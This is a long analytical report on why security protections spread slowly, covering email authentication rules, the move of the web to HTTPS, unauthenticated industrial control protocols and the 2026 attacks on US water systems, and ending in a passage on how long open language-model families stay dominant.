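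- align the domain in the From line with the one that SPF or DKIM authenticates;
- keep reported spam below 0.3 per cent and let people leave marketing lists with one click.

Yahoo adopted similar conditions without stating a minimum volume (Dyba, 2024, *Google and Yahoo's New Email Requirements and Recommendations*). Microsoft followed in May 2025. According to Länge and colleagues, Microsoft recommends rejection but also accepts "none".

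Google introduced the penalties gradually. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists temporary refusals, permanent refusals and delivery to the spam folder, and announces stricter enforcement from November 2025. Google permanently treats any domain that has ever reached the bulk threshold as a bulk sender. It exempts forwarded messages and mailing lists from the alignment rule, which avoided repeating the trouble that strict policies had caused for lists.

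The rules do more to make honest companies authenticate their own mail than to stop forgers from using those companies' names. A forger who sends 200 messages a day falls under the lighter requirements. These require SPF or DKIM, which the forger can set up on their own domain, but they don't require that domain to match the one in the From address. If the forger impersonates a bank whose DMARC policy is "none", the bank has not asked Gmail to block or quarantine messages that fail the check, so the victim depends on Gmail's other filters.

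### What the before-and-after figures can support

Google reported that its users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages after the rules, that 265 billion fewer such messages were sent in 2024, and that 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays these figures. If the first two figures cover the same period, unauthenticated messages fell from roughly 408 billion to 143 billion. EasyDMARC found valid DMARC records on 523,921 of its 1.8 million domains in 2023 and on 858,782 in 2025.

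The rules very probably caused much of the growth in records. Berezin sees a step in the adoption curve when they arrived, and the records suggest that domain owners were completing a checklist. The most common record contains only the version number and the policy "none", without even a request for reports. Counting a variant without the final semicolon, 90,746 domains publish it, about a fifth of domains with a record. *The Rise of DMARC Adoption*, from another vendor, dmarcian, found that the vast majority of domains that joined dmarcian's service during the surge had stayed at "none".

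The effect on fraud is much less certain. Spammers can set up SPF too, so the 65 per cent drop in unauthenticated messages could include a good deal of unwanted mail that is now authenticated. The number of unauthenticated messages was also already falling. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, credits an earlier requirement for some form of authentication with a 75 per cent drop. Wen reports that users complained of 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year before, but Google had introduced new AI filters in the meantime, one of which blocked 20 per cent more spam.

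Separating these causes would require a comparison group of similar senders whom the rules did not affect. Google could compare domains that sent slightly fewer than 5,000 messages a day before the announcement with domains that sent slightly more. If only the larger senders improved, the rules would be the likely reason. This comparison would understate the effect if small senders complied as a precaution, and it would measure what senders did rather than how many people lost money. Another mailbox provider would be a poor comparison, because a domain's authentication records are public and help every receiver that checks them.

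A 2017 US government order, which is a rougher comparison, gave federal civilian agencies a year to adopt DMARC and required them to move to its "reject" policy. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14 per cent to over 91 per cent within 18 months. The agencies were a small, closed group and had no choice, so millions of private domains cannot be expected to move as fast. But the agencies had old mail systems and mailing lists like everyone else, so it is hard to blame these alone for the number of domains that remain at "none", which the largest mailbox providers have told domain owners is enough.

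### The price of relying on gatekeepers

The same concentration that made the rules effective leaves other people dependent on whoever writes them. According to Berezin, 44.6 per cent of the popular domains that receive mail ran their own mail servers in 2016, but only 22.4 per cent did by July 2026. Google now handles incoming mail for 21.8 per cent of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8 per cent. The next largest provider that Berezin could identify has 1.9 per cent. These are mostly organisations' mailboxes, whereas Google's sender rules protect personal Gmail accounts, so the shares show how concentrated email has become but don't measure Google's power to enforce its rules. A change to either company's filters can now affect a large part of the world's mail overnight, and senders have no say in it.

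The rules cannot have started this decline, since it was well under way before 2024, and SPF and DKIM take little work to set up. Small servers have more difficulty with reputation. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs two mail servers for family members, complained that Gmail usually marked their messages as spam and that Microsoft claimed they were on a blocklist. The reader hesitated to adopt a stricter DMARC policy because it might make things worse. One complaint is weak evidence of how many senders have given up, but it shows why someone whose mail already has trouble getting through will be reluctant to ask receivers to reject more mail. Moving to Google or Microsoft is an easy way to avoid the problem.

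Authentication is also a weak filter for fraud. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) examined mail sent to businesses in 2020 and early 2021. Only 10.4 per cent of the phishing messages passed DMARC, but so did fewer than half of the legitimate ones, and authentication results were the least useful of the features used to tell them apart. Legitimate senders have become better at authenticating their mail since then, so a failure is probably more suspicious today. A pass still does little to rule out fraud, because a criminal can authenticate a new domain as easily as a shop can, or send from an account they have broken into.

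Authentication gives the receiver a domain name it can hold responsible. If forger.example sends thousands of scams, a provider can block the domain, and the criminal has to start again with a new one. Because Google limits how much mail it accepts from each domain, it advises new senders to start with a small volume and increase it slowly. This slows down criminals who change domains every week, but also honest newcomers who run their own mail servers.

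## Reversing a default: how encrypted web connections became normal

Google and Yahoo got many domain owners to publish an email policy, but far fewer to enforce one. Encryption on the web has spread much further and is the best evidence that people can add a missing protection to a design already in wide use.

Browsers fetch pages using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which dates from 1991 and has no security of its own. Anyone on the path between browser and site, such as whoever runs a café's wireless network, can read or change a page on the way. HTTPS carries the same messages over an encrypted connection, and the browser checks the site's certificate before it requests the page.

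### Two decades as an option

HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, when Netscape developed its encryption protocol, the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). As Bucknall and colleagues recount, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), in 1999 and a standard for running HTTP over it in 2000. For most of the web's history, then, encryption was available but optional. Online shops used it because the payment card industry required them to, and most other sites did without.

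*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that 44 of 100 leading sites sent visitors to HTTPS by default in February 2017. Later that year the number reached 71, according to Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*. Two browser makers published the most recent large measurements, Mozilla in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) and Google in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

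| Date | What was counted | Share using HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| February 2016 | 100 leading sites, by default | 24% | Felt and colleagues |
| February 2017 | The same 100 sites | 44% | Felt and colleagues |
| February 2017 | About a million sites, by default | 10% | Felt and colleagues |
| Later in 2017 | 100 leading sites, by default | 71% | Google |
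| January 2025 | Page loads in Firefox | 92% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Page loads in Chrome, public sites only | 97% to over 99%, depending on the operating system | Thompson and colleagues |

Encryption looks more common when measured by page loads than by sites, because a few popular sites receive most visits. The encrypted share of page loads also depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who each read nine unencrypted Google search results. One opens them all in new tabs, so only the Google page is encrypted, which is one page load in ten. The other goes back to Google after each result, so about half the page loads are encrypted.

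The Firefox figure covers more than 140 million users. Of the 8 per cent of page loads without HTTPS, most went to local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. These are hard to protect because many homes use the same address, 192.168.0.1, so a certification authority has no single owner to certify. Only 2.4 per cent of page loads were unencrypted visits to public sites. HTTPS use was still very uneven, at 96.8 per cent of page loads in North America but 55.2 per cent in Myanmar and 51.2 per cent in Sudan.

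### Why site owners did without it

To offer HTTPS, a site's owner had to obtain a certificate, install it, configure the server and renew the certificate before it expired. The owner also had to find every image, script and advertisement that the site's pages loaded over HTTP, because browsers may block these on an encrypted page. A newspaper might therefore have had to wait for its advertising suppliers to switch first.

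Certificates cost money too. In 2018 GoDaddy, a large hosting company, charged $60 for the simplest kind and $199 for one with more thorough checks on the owner (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018, *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*). A bank could easily pay that, but it was a lot for someone with a personal blog. The blogger also got little in return, since an eavesdropper on a café's network harms the blog's readers, not its owner.

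None of these costs depended much on how many unencrypted sites already existed. If old equipment and old habits had been the main obstacle, new sites should have adopted HTTPS more often than old ones. Mirian and colleagues looked for this pattern among the million most popular sites in August 2017 and found that a site's age barely predicted whether it supported HTTPS. Two of their methods for estimating age covered only 200 sites, but a third covered nearly 200,000 and produced similar results for less popular sites.

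This counts against premise 2, at least in its simplest form. The installed base did matter indirectly, because browser makers had to keep accepting HTTP to support old sites, so new sites could leave out encryption and still get visitors.

### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority that opened in late 2015, made certificates free and removed much of the work of getting one. Its software checks that the website's owner controls the domain, for instance by having the owner's server display a particular file, then issues the certificate without human involvement. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Let's Encrypt* that hosting companies and makers of server software built this process into their products, which meant that many owners never had to deal with it. The authority had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019. By January 2026, 60.7 per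 cent of all websites used it, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026).

The popularity of Let's Encrypt does not prove that it caused the growth, because some of those sites would have bought a certificate elsewhere. Mirian and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the top 10,000 sites with the rest of the top million. Among sites that changed their certification authority, 29 per cent of the less popular ones moved to Let's Encrypt, against 7.7 per cent of the top sites. So price or convenience mattered more to the less popular sites. But these sites already had certificates, so the comparison cannot show how many others would have stayed unencrypted without Let's Encrypt.

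Differences between hosting companies also suggest that making HTTPS free and automatic increased its use. Cloudflare turned on HTTPS automatically at no charge, and 80.6 per cent of its less popular sites supported it. At GoDaddy, which charged for HTTPS or did not offer it on its cheapest plan, 23.8 per cent did. Mirian and colleagues concluded that free, automatic HTTPS was a compelling combination. Their figures for OVH, a French company, make this less certain. OVH also turned on HTTPS automatically, but only 49.2 per cent of its less popular sites had it, a smaller share than at Amazon, where customers had to set it up themselves. Site owners who care about security may also be more likely to choose Cloudflare.

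### Warnings, rankings and a government order

In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages. Chrome later extended its "Not secure" label to any HTTP page where someone typed, and in July 2018 to all HTTP pages. The labels gave site owners a reason to adopt encryption, because a shop's customers could now see that its pages were not secure. Browser makers also restricted some new features to HTTPS, including one that lets a page work offline.

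The timing fits the warnings being one cause of the growth in HTTPS, but not the only one. The number of leading sites using HTTPS by default rose by 20 in the year before February 2017, when the first warnings had only just appeared, and by 27 in the following months. Site owners may have acted early because they knew the warnings were coming. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among leading sites to public demand and the restricted features, and the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms. They did not test these explanations, and most of them worked for Google or Mozilla, which were promoting HTTPS.

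Google also gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search rankings, which it called "a very lightweight signal". Nobody seems to have measured how many site owners switched because of it. GoDaddy, which sold certificates, apparently thought it would persuade people, since it advertised that a certificate would "boost your Google rank".

The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Bucknall and colleagues count this requirement among the changes that finally made HTTPS widespread. Federal sites are a tiny part of the web, so the requirement must have had little direct effect on overall HTTPS use, but it may have pushed contractors to support encryption for their other customers.

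All of these changes fell within a few years, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the overall growth. Kerschbaumer and colleagues observe that the share of encrypted page loads doubled between 2016 and 2019 and credit "whatever combination" of factors was responsible. We can still roughly separate the causes by type of site. Large companies could always afford certificates, so free ones cannot explain why so many leading sites switched in 2016 and 2017. Pressure from browser makers and the public better explains those switches. For small sites, a warning would have achieved much less if fixing the problem had still cost $60 and taken a weekend.

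### How an attacker keeps a visitor on the old version

A site that supports HTTPS does not necessarily protect its visitors, because browsers still accept HTTP. Suppose a customer at a café types bank.example, and the browser first tries HTTP. An attacker who controls the wireless network can carry out a downgrade attack, which forces the connection to use the older, weaker version:

1. The attacker intercepts the request before the bank can redirect the browser to HTTPS.
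2. The attacker opens an encrypted connection to the bank and fetches the login page.
3. The attacker passes the page to the customer over HTTP, after changing its links so that they also use HTTP.
4. The customer enters a password. The attacker reads it and forwards it to the bank.

The bank sees an ordinary encrypted visit, and the customer sees the real login page. A freely available tool called SSLStrip automates the attack.

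HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), standardised in 2012, stops attackers from intercepting unencrypted requests to a site after a browser's first secure visit. A bank's server, for example, adds a line to its encrypted replies telling browsers to use only HTTPS for its site for a stated period, such as a year. The browser stores the instruction and sends the site no HTTP requests during that period.

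The first visit is still unprotected, much as with SSH, because the browser has not yet received the instruction. Browser makers include a preload list, a file of sites the browser must always contact over HTTPS. Any site owner can apply to join. The list had just over 106,000 entries in early 2025, according to Kerschbaumer and colleagues, who acknowledge that it cannot grow to cover billions of sites. It still works fairly well because so much traffic goes to the most popular sites.

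For sites that have not asked for HSTS, Firefox can try HTTPS first and return to HTTP if that fails. This helps when somebody follows an old link, but it does not stop the attacker in the café, who can block the encrypted attempt to force the browser back to HTTP. A stricter setting asks the user before falling back. Only about two million people turned it on in Firefox, and about a third of them later turned it off.

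### Chrome changes its default

Google offered a similar strict setting in Chrome from 2022. In October 2025 it announced that it would turn the setting on for everyone a year later, with the release of Chrome 154. Thompson and colleagues said Google was making the change because HTTPS use had hardly grown since about 2020 and because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to send someone malicious software.

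Chrome now asks users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site. Google kept to its schedule for this change, turning the setting on for users of Chrome's enhanced protection mode earlier in 2026 and then for everyone by default, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on 21 October in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. The old "Not secure" label appeared only after Chrome had connected, when an attacker might already have read or altered the data.

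The new warning is practical because users now rarely see it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no warnings in a given week. Chrome repeats the warning for a site only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks, and it exempts local addresses. In 2015 more than half of page loads in Chrome were unencrypted, so even with these limits people would have seen the warning far more often, and many might have learned to dismiss it automatically. Users can still dismiss it, so a careless user remains vulnerable to a downgrade to an unencrypted connection.

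Browser makers have not blocked HTTP. Kerschbaumer and colleagues argue that doing so would cut off access to valuable old sites that nobody will upgrade. They suggest that browsers might instead block unencrypted sites created after a certain date and still open older ones. That would end the indirect effect of the installed base, but browsers have no reliable way to tell how old a site is.

### What made the reversal possible

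The first condition was that a site could protect its visitors without waiting for other sites. Browsers had supported HTTPS since the 1990s, so it worked as soon as an owner installed a certificate, although sites that carried advertising sometimes had to wait for their ad suppliers to support it too. The owner paid for the change, but most of the benefit went to others. Cheaper certificates and outside pressure could therefore succeed without sites agreeing to switch together.

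A site could also offer HTTP and HTTPS side by side, check that HTTPS worked, and then redirect visitors to it. Supporting both made downgrade attacks possible, so browser makers had to restrict HTTP later, once few people still needed it.

Finally, a handful of browser makers could press everyone else to change, and they still can. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on one common type of certificate authority key, as part of its preparations for quantum computers. Owners of affected sites have until 15 March 2027, a little over three months, to replace their certificates. After that, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning on sites that still use the old ones. Site owners had no vote on this, which is a drawback of letting browser makers change the web so quickly.

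Routing can run old and new versions side by side, but signed paths lack the first condition, since a network gains almost nothing until the other networks on the path sign too. An equivalent of HSTS would not help much, because a network cannot promise that other networks further along the path will preserve its signatures. A bank can promise to always use HTTPS because only the bank and the browser need to support it. Routing also has no real counterpart to the browser makers. Chrome's users can click through a warning and still reach the site, but a carrier that refused every unsigned path would cut its own customers off from much of the internet.

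## Industrial control: equipment that outlives its security assumptions

Browser makers could reverse a default partly because browsers update themselves every few weeks. The small computers that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers rarely change once they work. Owners keep them for decades, and many of these computers still accept commands in formats designed before such equipment was connected to outside networks.

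A long asset lifetime, the time an owner keeps equipment in service, can make a design persist even without network effects, in which people keep a design because others use it. A water company with 200 controllers that replaced eight a year would keep each one for 25 years. If every controller it bought from today checked signatures, half of its controllers would still lack the check after twelve and a half years. The delay would be just as long if no other company used that kind of controller.

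The company doesn't face an adoption threshold for its own commands either. Like the organisations that replaced Telnet with SSH, it controls both ends of the connection, here the control room and the gates, so signing protects it whatever other companies do. Industrial control is therefore a test of premise 2 with most of the coordination problem removed, and the protections have still spread slowly.

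### What a controller does, and what a Modbus message contains

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs machinery. It reads its sensors, works through a stored program, sets its outputs and starts again, usually many times a second. At a pumping station, the program might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below two metres and stop it at four. Staff in a control room watch the readings on a screen and can send commands, such as a new starting level for the pump. Engineers can often load a whole new program over the same connection.

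Modicon, an American maker of controllers, published the Modbus protocol in 1979 to carry such commands. In its original form, a message has four fields:

1. the address of the device that should act, such as gate 7;
2. a function code, which tells the device to read or write a value;
3. the data, such as which stored value to change and the new setting, 40;
4. an error check, a number calculated from the rest of the message.

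None of these fields identifies the sender. The error check detects accidental damage in transmission, but anyone who writes a message can calculate the correct check value. The message to the reservoir gate in the first example did include the words "control room", although the gate never checked them.

Modbus's lack of authentication made sense at the time. One controlling computer shared a cable with its devices, and the devices spoke only when that computer addressed them. Commands had only one legitimate source, and anyone forging them needed access to the cable. In 1999 Schneider Electric, by then the owner of Modicon, published a version for TCP/IP networks. It added a number for matching replies to requests, a protocol number and a length, but still no way to verify who sent a request. This design made it easy to pass messages on to old devices, but it also kept the assumption that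 anyone able to send a command was allowed to, even on networks that many machines could share.

DNP3, a protocol from 1993 that many electricity and water companies use, includes a source address in each message. The basic protocol does not verify this address, so an attacker can forge the control room's. An optional extension, DNP3 Secure Authentication, lets a device require the sender of an important command to prove that it knows a secret key before the device acts.

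### How private cables became shared networks

Premise 1 clearly holds for Modbus, but the missing check did little harm while the equipment was isolated. *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected* (Carhart, 2026) explains how that changed. (OT, or operational technology, is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes.) Until 15 or 20 years ago, each manufacturer designed its own hardware and trained its own technicians, which was expensive. Owners then switched to Windows computers and ordinary office networking, which were cheaper to buy and replace and familiar to more technicians. Manufacturers also began installing nearly identical layouts for customers in different industries and countries. An intruder who has learned one plant's network may therefore know a good deal about others.

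Carhart, who responds to attacks on industrial control systems, is frustrated by office security staff who ask why nobody disconnects them. A wind farm has many separate generators that somebody has to coordinate remotely. Operators also can't turn up its output as they can a gas plant's, so they need detailed readings and very fast adjustments to keep the grid stable. These needs are a convincing reason to keep a power grid connected, but the case is weaker for a village water tank, where remote readings may save a technician a drive, although the pump can run for days without them.

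### What operators told CISA

*Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, a study CISA published in February 2026, examines why uptake has been slow. CISA interviewed owners and operators in water and wastewater, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), it asked what makes them want secure communication and what prevents them from adopting it. CISA concluded that the technical solutions already exist, but cost, complexity and operational risk are obstacles to adoption.

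MeriTalk quotes the agency as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available "for over two decades". Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists DNP3 Secure Authentication and Modbus Security among them. The two-decade figure is wrong for Modbus, whose secure version came out in 2018. A company that bought a Modbus controller in 2005 could not have chosen the secure version, and the controller may have many years left.

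Operators wanted message signing because it stops forged commands, but they objected to the price. Upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component originally did, and some manufacturers also charge a licence fee. Suppose a controller costs £3,000 and lasts 25 years, and its maker could have included signing for another £300, or £12 a year. An owner who pays £3,000 to add signing after 15 years gets ten years' use from it, at £300 a year.

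That increase supports the advice to include protections early, but it supports premise 2 only in part. Signing became more expensive because the controller was already in service, and it would have become just as expensive even if nobody else had owned one. Wide use adds a different problem, because a new controller usually has to work with older equipment from several makers, so buyers keep asking for Modbus and manufacturers keep supplying it. The protocol can outlast every device that first used it, as Stephenson's railway gauge outlasted his track.

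Some operators worried that signing and checking messages might take too long on devices with weak processors. IEC 61850, a family of standards for electrical substations, requires certain protection messages, such as an order to open a circuit breaker during a fault, to take no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end. Delay is a serious objection in a substation, but it is a poor reason to leave a reservoir unprotected, because a sluice gate takes far longer than 3 milliseconds to move.

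Certificates were another worry. An expired certificate on a website triggers a warning to visitors until the owner renews it, but one on a controller might cause equipment to discard a critical safety message. Most of the operators found certificates difficult to manage and needed outside help. They looked after the field devices while security teams looked after the certificates, and neither group was always fully responsible for renewals. *Limitations of IEC62351-3's public key management* found that a product could conform to a security standard for electricity grids and still be open to attacks that interrupt service, because the standard's rules for checking and revoking certificates were too vague.

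One obstacle was that many operators mistakenly assumed secure communication meant encrypting everything, and feared that their engineers could no longer read the traffic when something went wrong. Signing leaves the traffic readable. CISA recommends signing widely and encrypting only where secrecy matters, as with passwords.

GovWin's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes CISA's suggested phased approach. An owner first has devices sign their messages without discarding those that fail the signature check, then tightens the rules as confidence grows. This way, a forgotten certificate doesn't cause an outage. But the first phase resembles an email policy of "none", and most domain owners who began with that policy did not move to a stricter one.

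Interviews can show which reasons operators give, but not how much each reason matters. An operator who never looked into signing may still mention the price, and one who fears delays may not have measured them. People who agree to discuss secure protocols with a government agency have also probably thought about them more than most. Stronger evidence would come from a comparison like the one between web hosts that included HTTPS free and those that charged for it. If plants whose controllers arrived with signing switched on kept using it, while similar plants that had to buy a licence didn't use it, price and effort would be the likely explanation.

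### Replacing a controller or wrapping its traffic

An owner who wants authentication before the old controllers wear out can replace them or "wrap" their traffic. Wrapping leaves the controllers unchanged and adds a gateway, a small protective computer, at each end of the connection. A command to a pumping station then travels as follows.

1. The control room's software sends an ordinary Modbus command.
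2. The gateway beside it adds proof of origin and sends the protected message across the wider network.
3. The gateway at the pumping station checks the proof and discards the message if it fails.
4. If it passes, the gateway removes the proof and hands the original command to the controller.

With a gateway, the controller needs no new processor or software. This is useful because changing a controller may require a new safety certification, and some hardware cannot run the cryptography at all. One gateway can also protect several controllers on the same site.

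The protection ends at the second gateway. A contractor's infected laptop, plugged in behind it, can still send the controller any command. A replacement controller that checks signatures itself would reject those commands, unless the laptop held a valid key. Neither method helps if an intruder takes over the control room's computer, because commands from that computer would pass both checks.

Gateways also need maintenance and can fail. GovWin reports that one owner interviewed for the study had to remove a whole system after the supplier of its proprietary technology went out of business. Owners do better to wrap equipment that has many years of service left and replace equipment that is due for retirement soon. An owner who installs gateways may feel less need to buy controllers with signing, which would keep the old protocol in use longer.

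### OT:ICEFALL and protections that did not work

A replacement helps only if its protections work. In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of weaknesses in industrial products. CISA (2022) listed 56 of them in four groups: insecure engineering protocols, weak cryptography or broken authentication, insecure firmware updates, and native functions that let an intruder run code. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* later put the total at 61 weaknesses at 13 manufacturers. Ten years before the study, the consultancy Digital Bond had examined similar equipment in Project Basecamp and coined the phrase "insecure by design".

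Only nine of the original 56 weaknesses came from protocols without authentication, according to Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*. The researchers also found many broken authentication schemes, and 38 per cent of all the weaknesses could expose login details. SiliconANGLE's *‘Icefall’ vulnerabilities in leading operational technology products open door to hackers* (2022) reported that many of the products had nevertheless been sold as secure by design or carried a security certificate.

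These counts cover only products that Forescout chose to examine, so they don't measure how many plants were at risk, and some manufacturers will have improved their equipment since. But the weaknesses are a reason not to treat the presence of a safety property as proof of protection. A password check that was badly designed from the start can go unfixed in a pumping station for as long as a missing one. Forescout expected many of the weaknesses to remain for a long time because they affected the products' core functions.

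### The attacks on American water systems in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Since 27 July, water companies in at least seven states had reported attacks on controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The intruders reached the controllers over the internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set passwords that staff did not know. Operators could no longer see what the equipment was doing, and in some cases could not control it.

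The damage depended on what each controller did and on whether staff could take over by hand. Some companies lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and others had flooding. At least one noticed discrepancies across several sites and then found altered programs on its controllers. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and plants that staff had to run manually for sustained periods.

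CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July, commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem (statement quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) cautions that this figure counts targets, some of which may not have been breached or may belong to the same company. Minnesota alone confirmed malicious activity involving more than 30 community water systems. Nobody has confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water, and ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits staff who quickly isolated the affected systems.

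By late August the US government had not publicly blamed anyone for the July attacks. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, attributes them to Iran. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the government had already accused an Iranian-affiliated group of a campaign against American controllers that began by March. That document was last updated five days before the first reported water incident, so it can't establish who was behind the incidents. It does describe more dangerous interference at one site, where intruders loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Changes of this kind also disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so operators received no warning.

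### Which weakness let the intruders in

Most of the evidence suggests that the July attacks exploited simpler failings than a lack of authentication in the protocols. The FBI and EPA write that the intruders were "turning on and setting passwords". Those controllers had a password check that the owners had left off, so the intruders used it to lock the owners out. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been on the internet.

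| Weakness | Remedy | Would the remedy have stopped the July intrusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can reach the controller | Put it behind a secure gateway | Very probably |
| The controller has no password, or a default one | Set a strong, unique password | Probably, if its password check is sound |
| The protocol does not authenticate commands | Make the controller reject unsigned changes | Probably, if the owner turns the check on |

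The weaknesses reinforce one another. Web servers are deliberately exposed to the whole internet, and most avoid compromise because they require authentication before anyone can change their settings. A controller that executes every well-formed command has no such check, so its safety depends entirely on keeping strangers from reaching it. Authentication in the protocol would have made direct exposure much less dangerous, but owners who had left a free password switched off might well have left optional signing off too.

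The installed equipment didn't prevent owners from fixing the first two weaknesses. EPA tells water companies that improvements often require changes in procedure rather than expensive equipment. The FBI notice recommends using the mechanical key switch that some controllers already have. Setting the switch to "run" blocks changes to the program and settings, so an engineer has to turn it before loading a new program. The switch doesn't block forged operating commands, but it makes the most damaging changes much harder to make remotely.

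The modems are harder to deal with than the passwords. On 30 July, Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) counted 4,148 Rockwell devices that answered over the internet, 59 per cent of them through three American cellular carriers. The count covers every industry and does not identify victims. According to CISA's alert, a supplier or contractor may have installed a modem without recording it, and routine scans may miss it. A water company may therefore believe a controller is isolated when anyone on the internet can reach it.

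### Whether isolation and monitoring are the better purchase

Many operators in CISA's study preferred to spend on continuous monitoring and on segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. They considered these costs more predictable and easier to justify. A firewall at the edge of a plant protects 50 old controllers without anyone touching equipment that works. Richard Groome, a specialist at the security firm e2e-assure, argues in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that owners who cannot change the protocol must watch it more closely. Dragos adds in a white paper that badly applied cryptography can make energy systems less reliable, and that encryption can hide traffic from the people looking for intruders. The engineering problems are real, though both firms sell monitoring and so have an interest in this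 conclusion.

The July attacks support the case for buying isolation first. Removing direct internet access would very probably have kept the intruders out, and it takes far less time than replacing a controller. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) similarly argues that a plant facing the faster attacks that AI agents allow can still control which of its equipment can be reached from the internet, even if it cannot install patches within three days.

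The attacks also show how isolation fails. The affected plants lacked signed commands, and their networks were also poorly isolated, in some cases perhaps because someone had added a modem for convenience. CISA warned that even water companies with mature security should check for such connections. GovWin reports that the agency doubts whether segmentation alone is enough, because Chinese state-sponsored intruders have repeatedly reached field networks that were supposed to be separate. Each time someone connects a new device or gives a contractor remote access, a boundary drawn years earlier becomes less reliable.

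Monitoring has a different weakness because it detects bad commands without blocking them. If a forged command opens a sluice gate, an alarm may limit the flood, but the gate has already moved. Monitoring also requires someone to respond. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and many small ones have little or no cybersecurity staff. For them, a controller that rejects unsigned commands would be more useful than alerts, provided someone else managed the certificates.

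The operators are therefore right to isolate old equipment first, and often to leave it behind a gateway until it is retired. Their case is much weaker for new equipment, because signing costs least to add at purchase and the purchase determines what the plant can do for decades. CISA urges manufacturers to include secure communication by default and to make the cryptography replaceable, since the signatures of the 2020s may not withstand quantum computers that arrive while the equipment is still running. A controller whose signing method can't be changed could eventually need a retrofit too, even though its maker included the safety property from the start.

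## Whether an open model family becomes entrenched as a protocol does

Controllers can last for decades but eventually wear out. Because a language model's weights never do, anyone who downloaded a copy in 2023 can keep using it as long as they have a computer that can load it. However, people starting new projects change models far more often than water companies change controllers.

A model family could become entrenched, as premise 3 supposes, in several ways. It may keep its lead over rivals, so that its developer keeps deciding which protections most new projects start with. Copies, with any flaws they contain, may stay in use after the family loses its lead. Derivatives may carry traits of their base model under other names long after people stop using the original. So far, the lead has been the least durable of these.

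### What the counts measure

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. They counted every request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, so a company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand machines adds one to the total, while an automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds 24 a day. The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but found the same trends in the other usage data they had.

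Download totals differ a lot between studies. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, whereas Lambert and Brand counted 476 million for all the Llama models they tracked up to March 2026. Shares and trends within one study are therefore more reliable than its totals.

The size of a lead also depends on which models a study counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models of every kind, including those that generate images or search text, and reports that Qwen and the Chinese developer DeepSeek together had 14 per cent of recent downloads. Lambert and Brand, who counted only language models, found that Qwen alone had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice as many as the next eight developers combined.

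### How long each family has led

New derivatives are probably the best measure of a lead, because each one reflects a new choice of which model to build on. The table uses Lambert and Brand's monthly figures. Mistral, a French company, made the first model family to lead in those figures.

| Family | Highest share of new derivatives | Month | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% | December 2023 | 4% or less |
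| Llama | 44% | August 2024 | 11% |
| Qwen | 69% | February 2026 | 69% |

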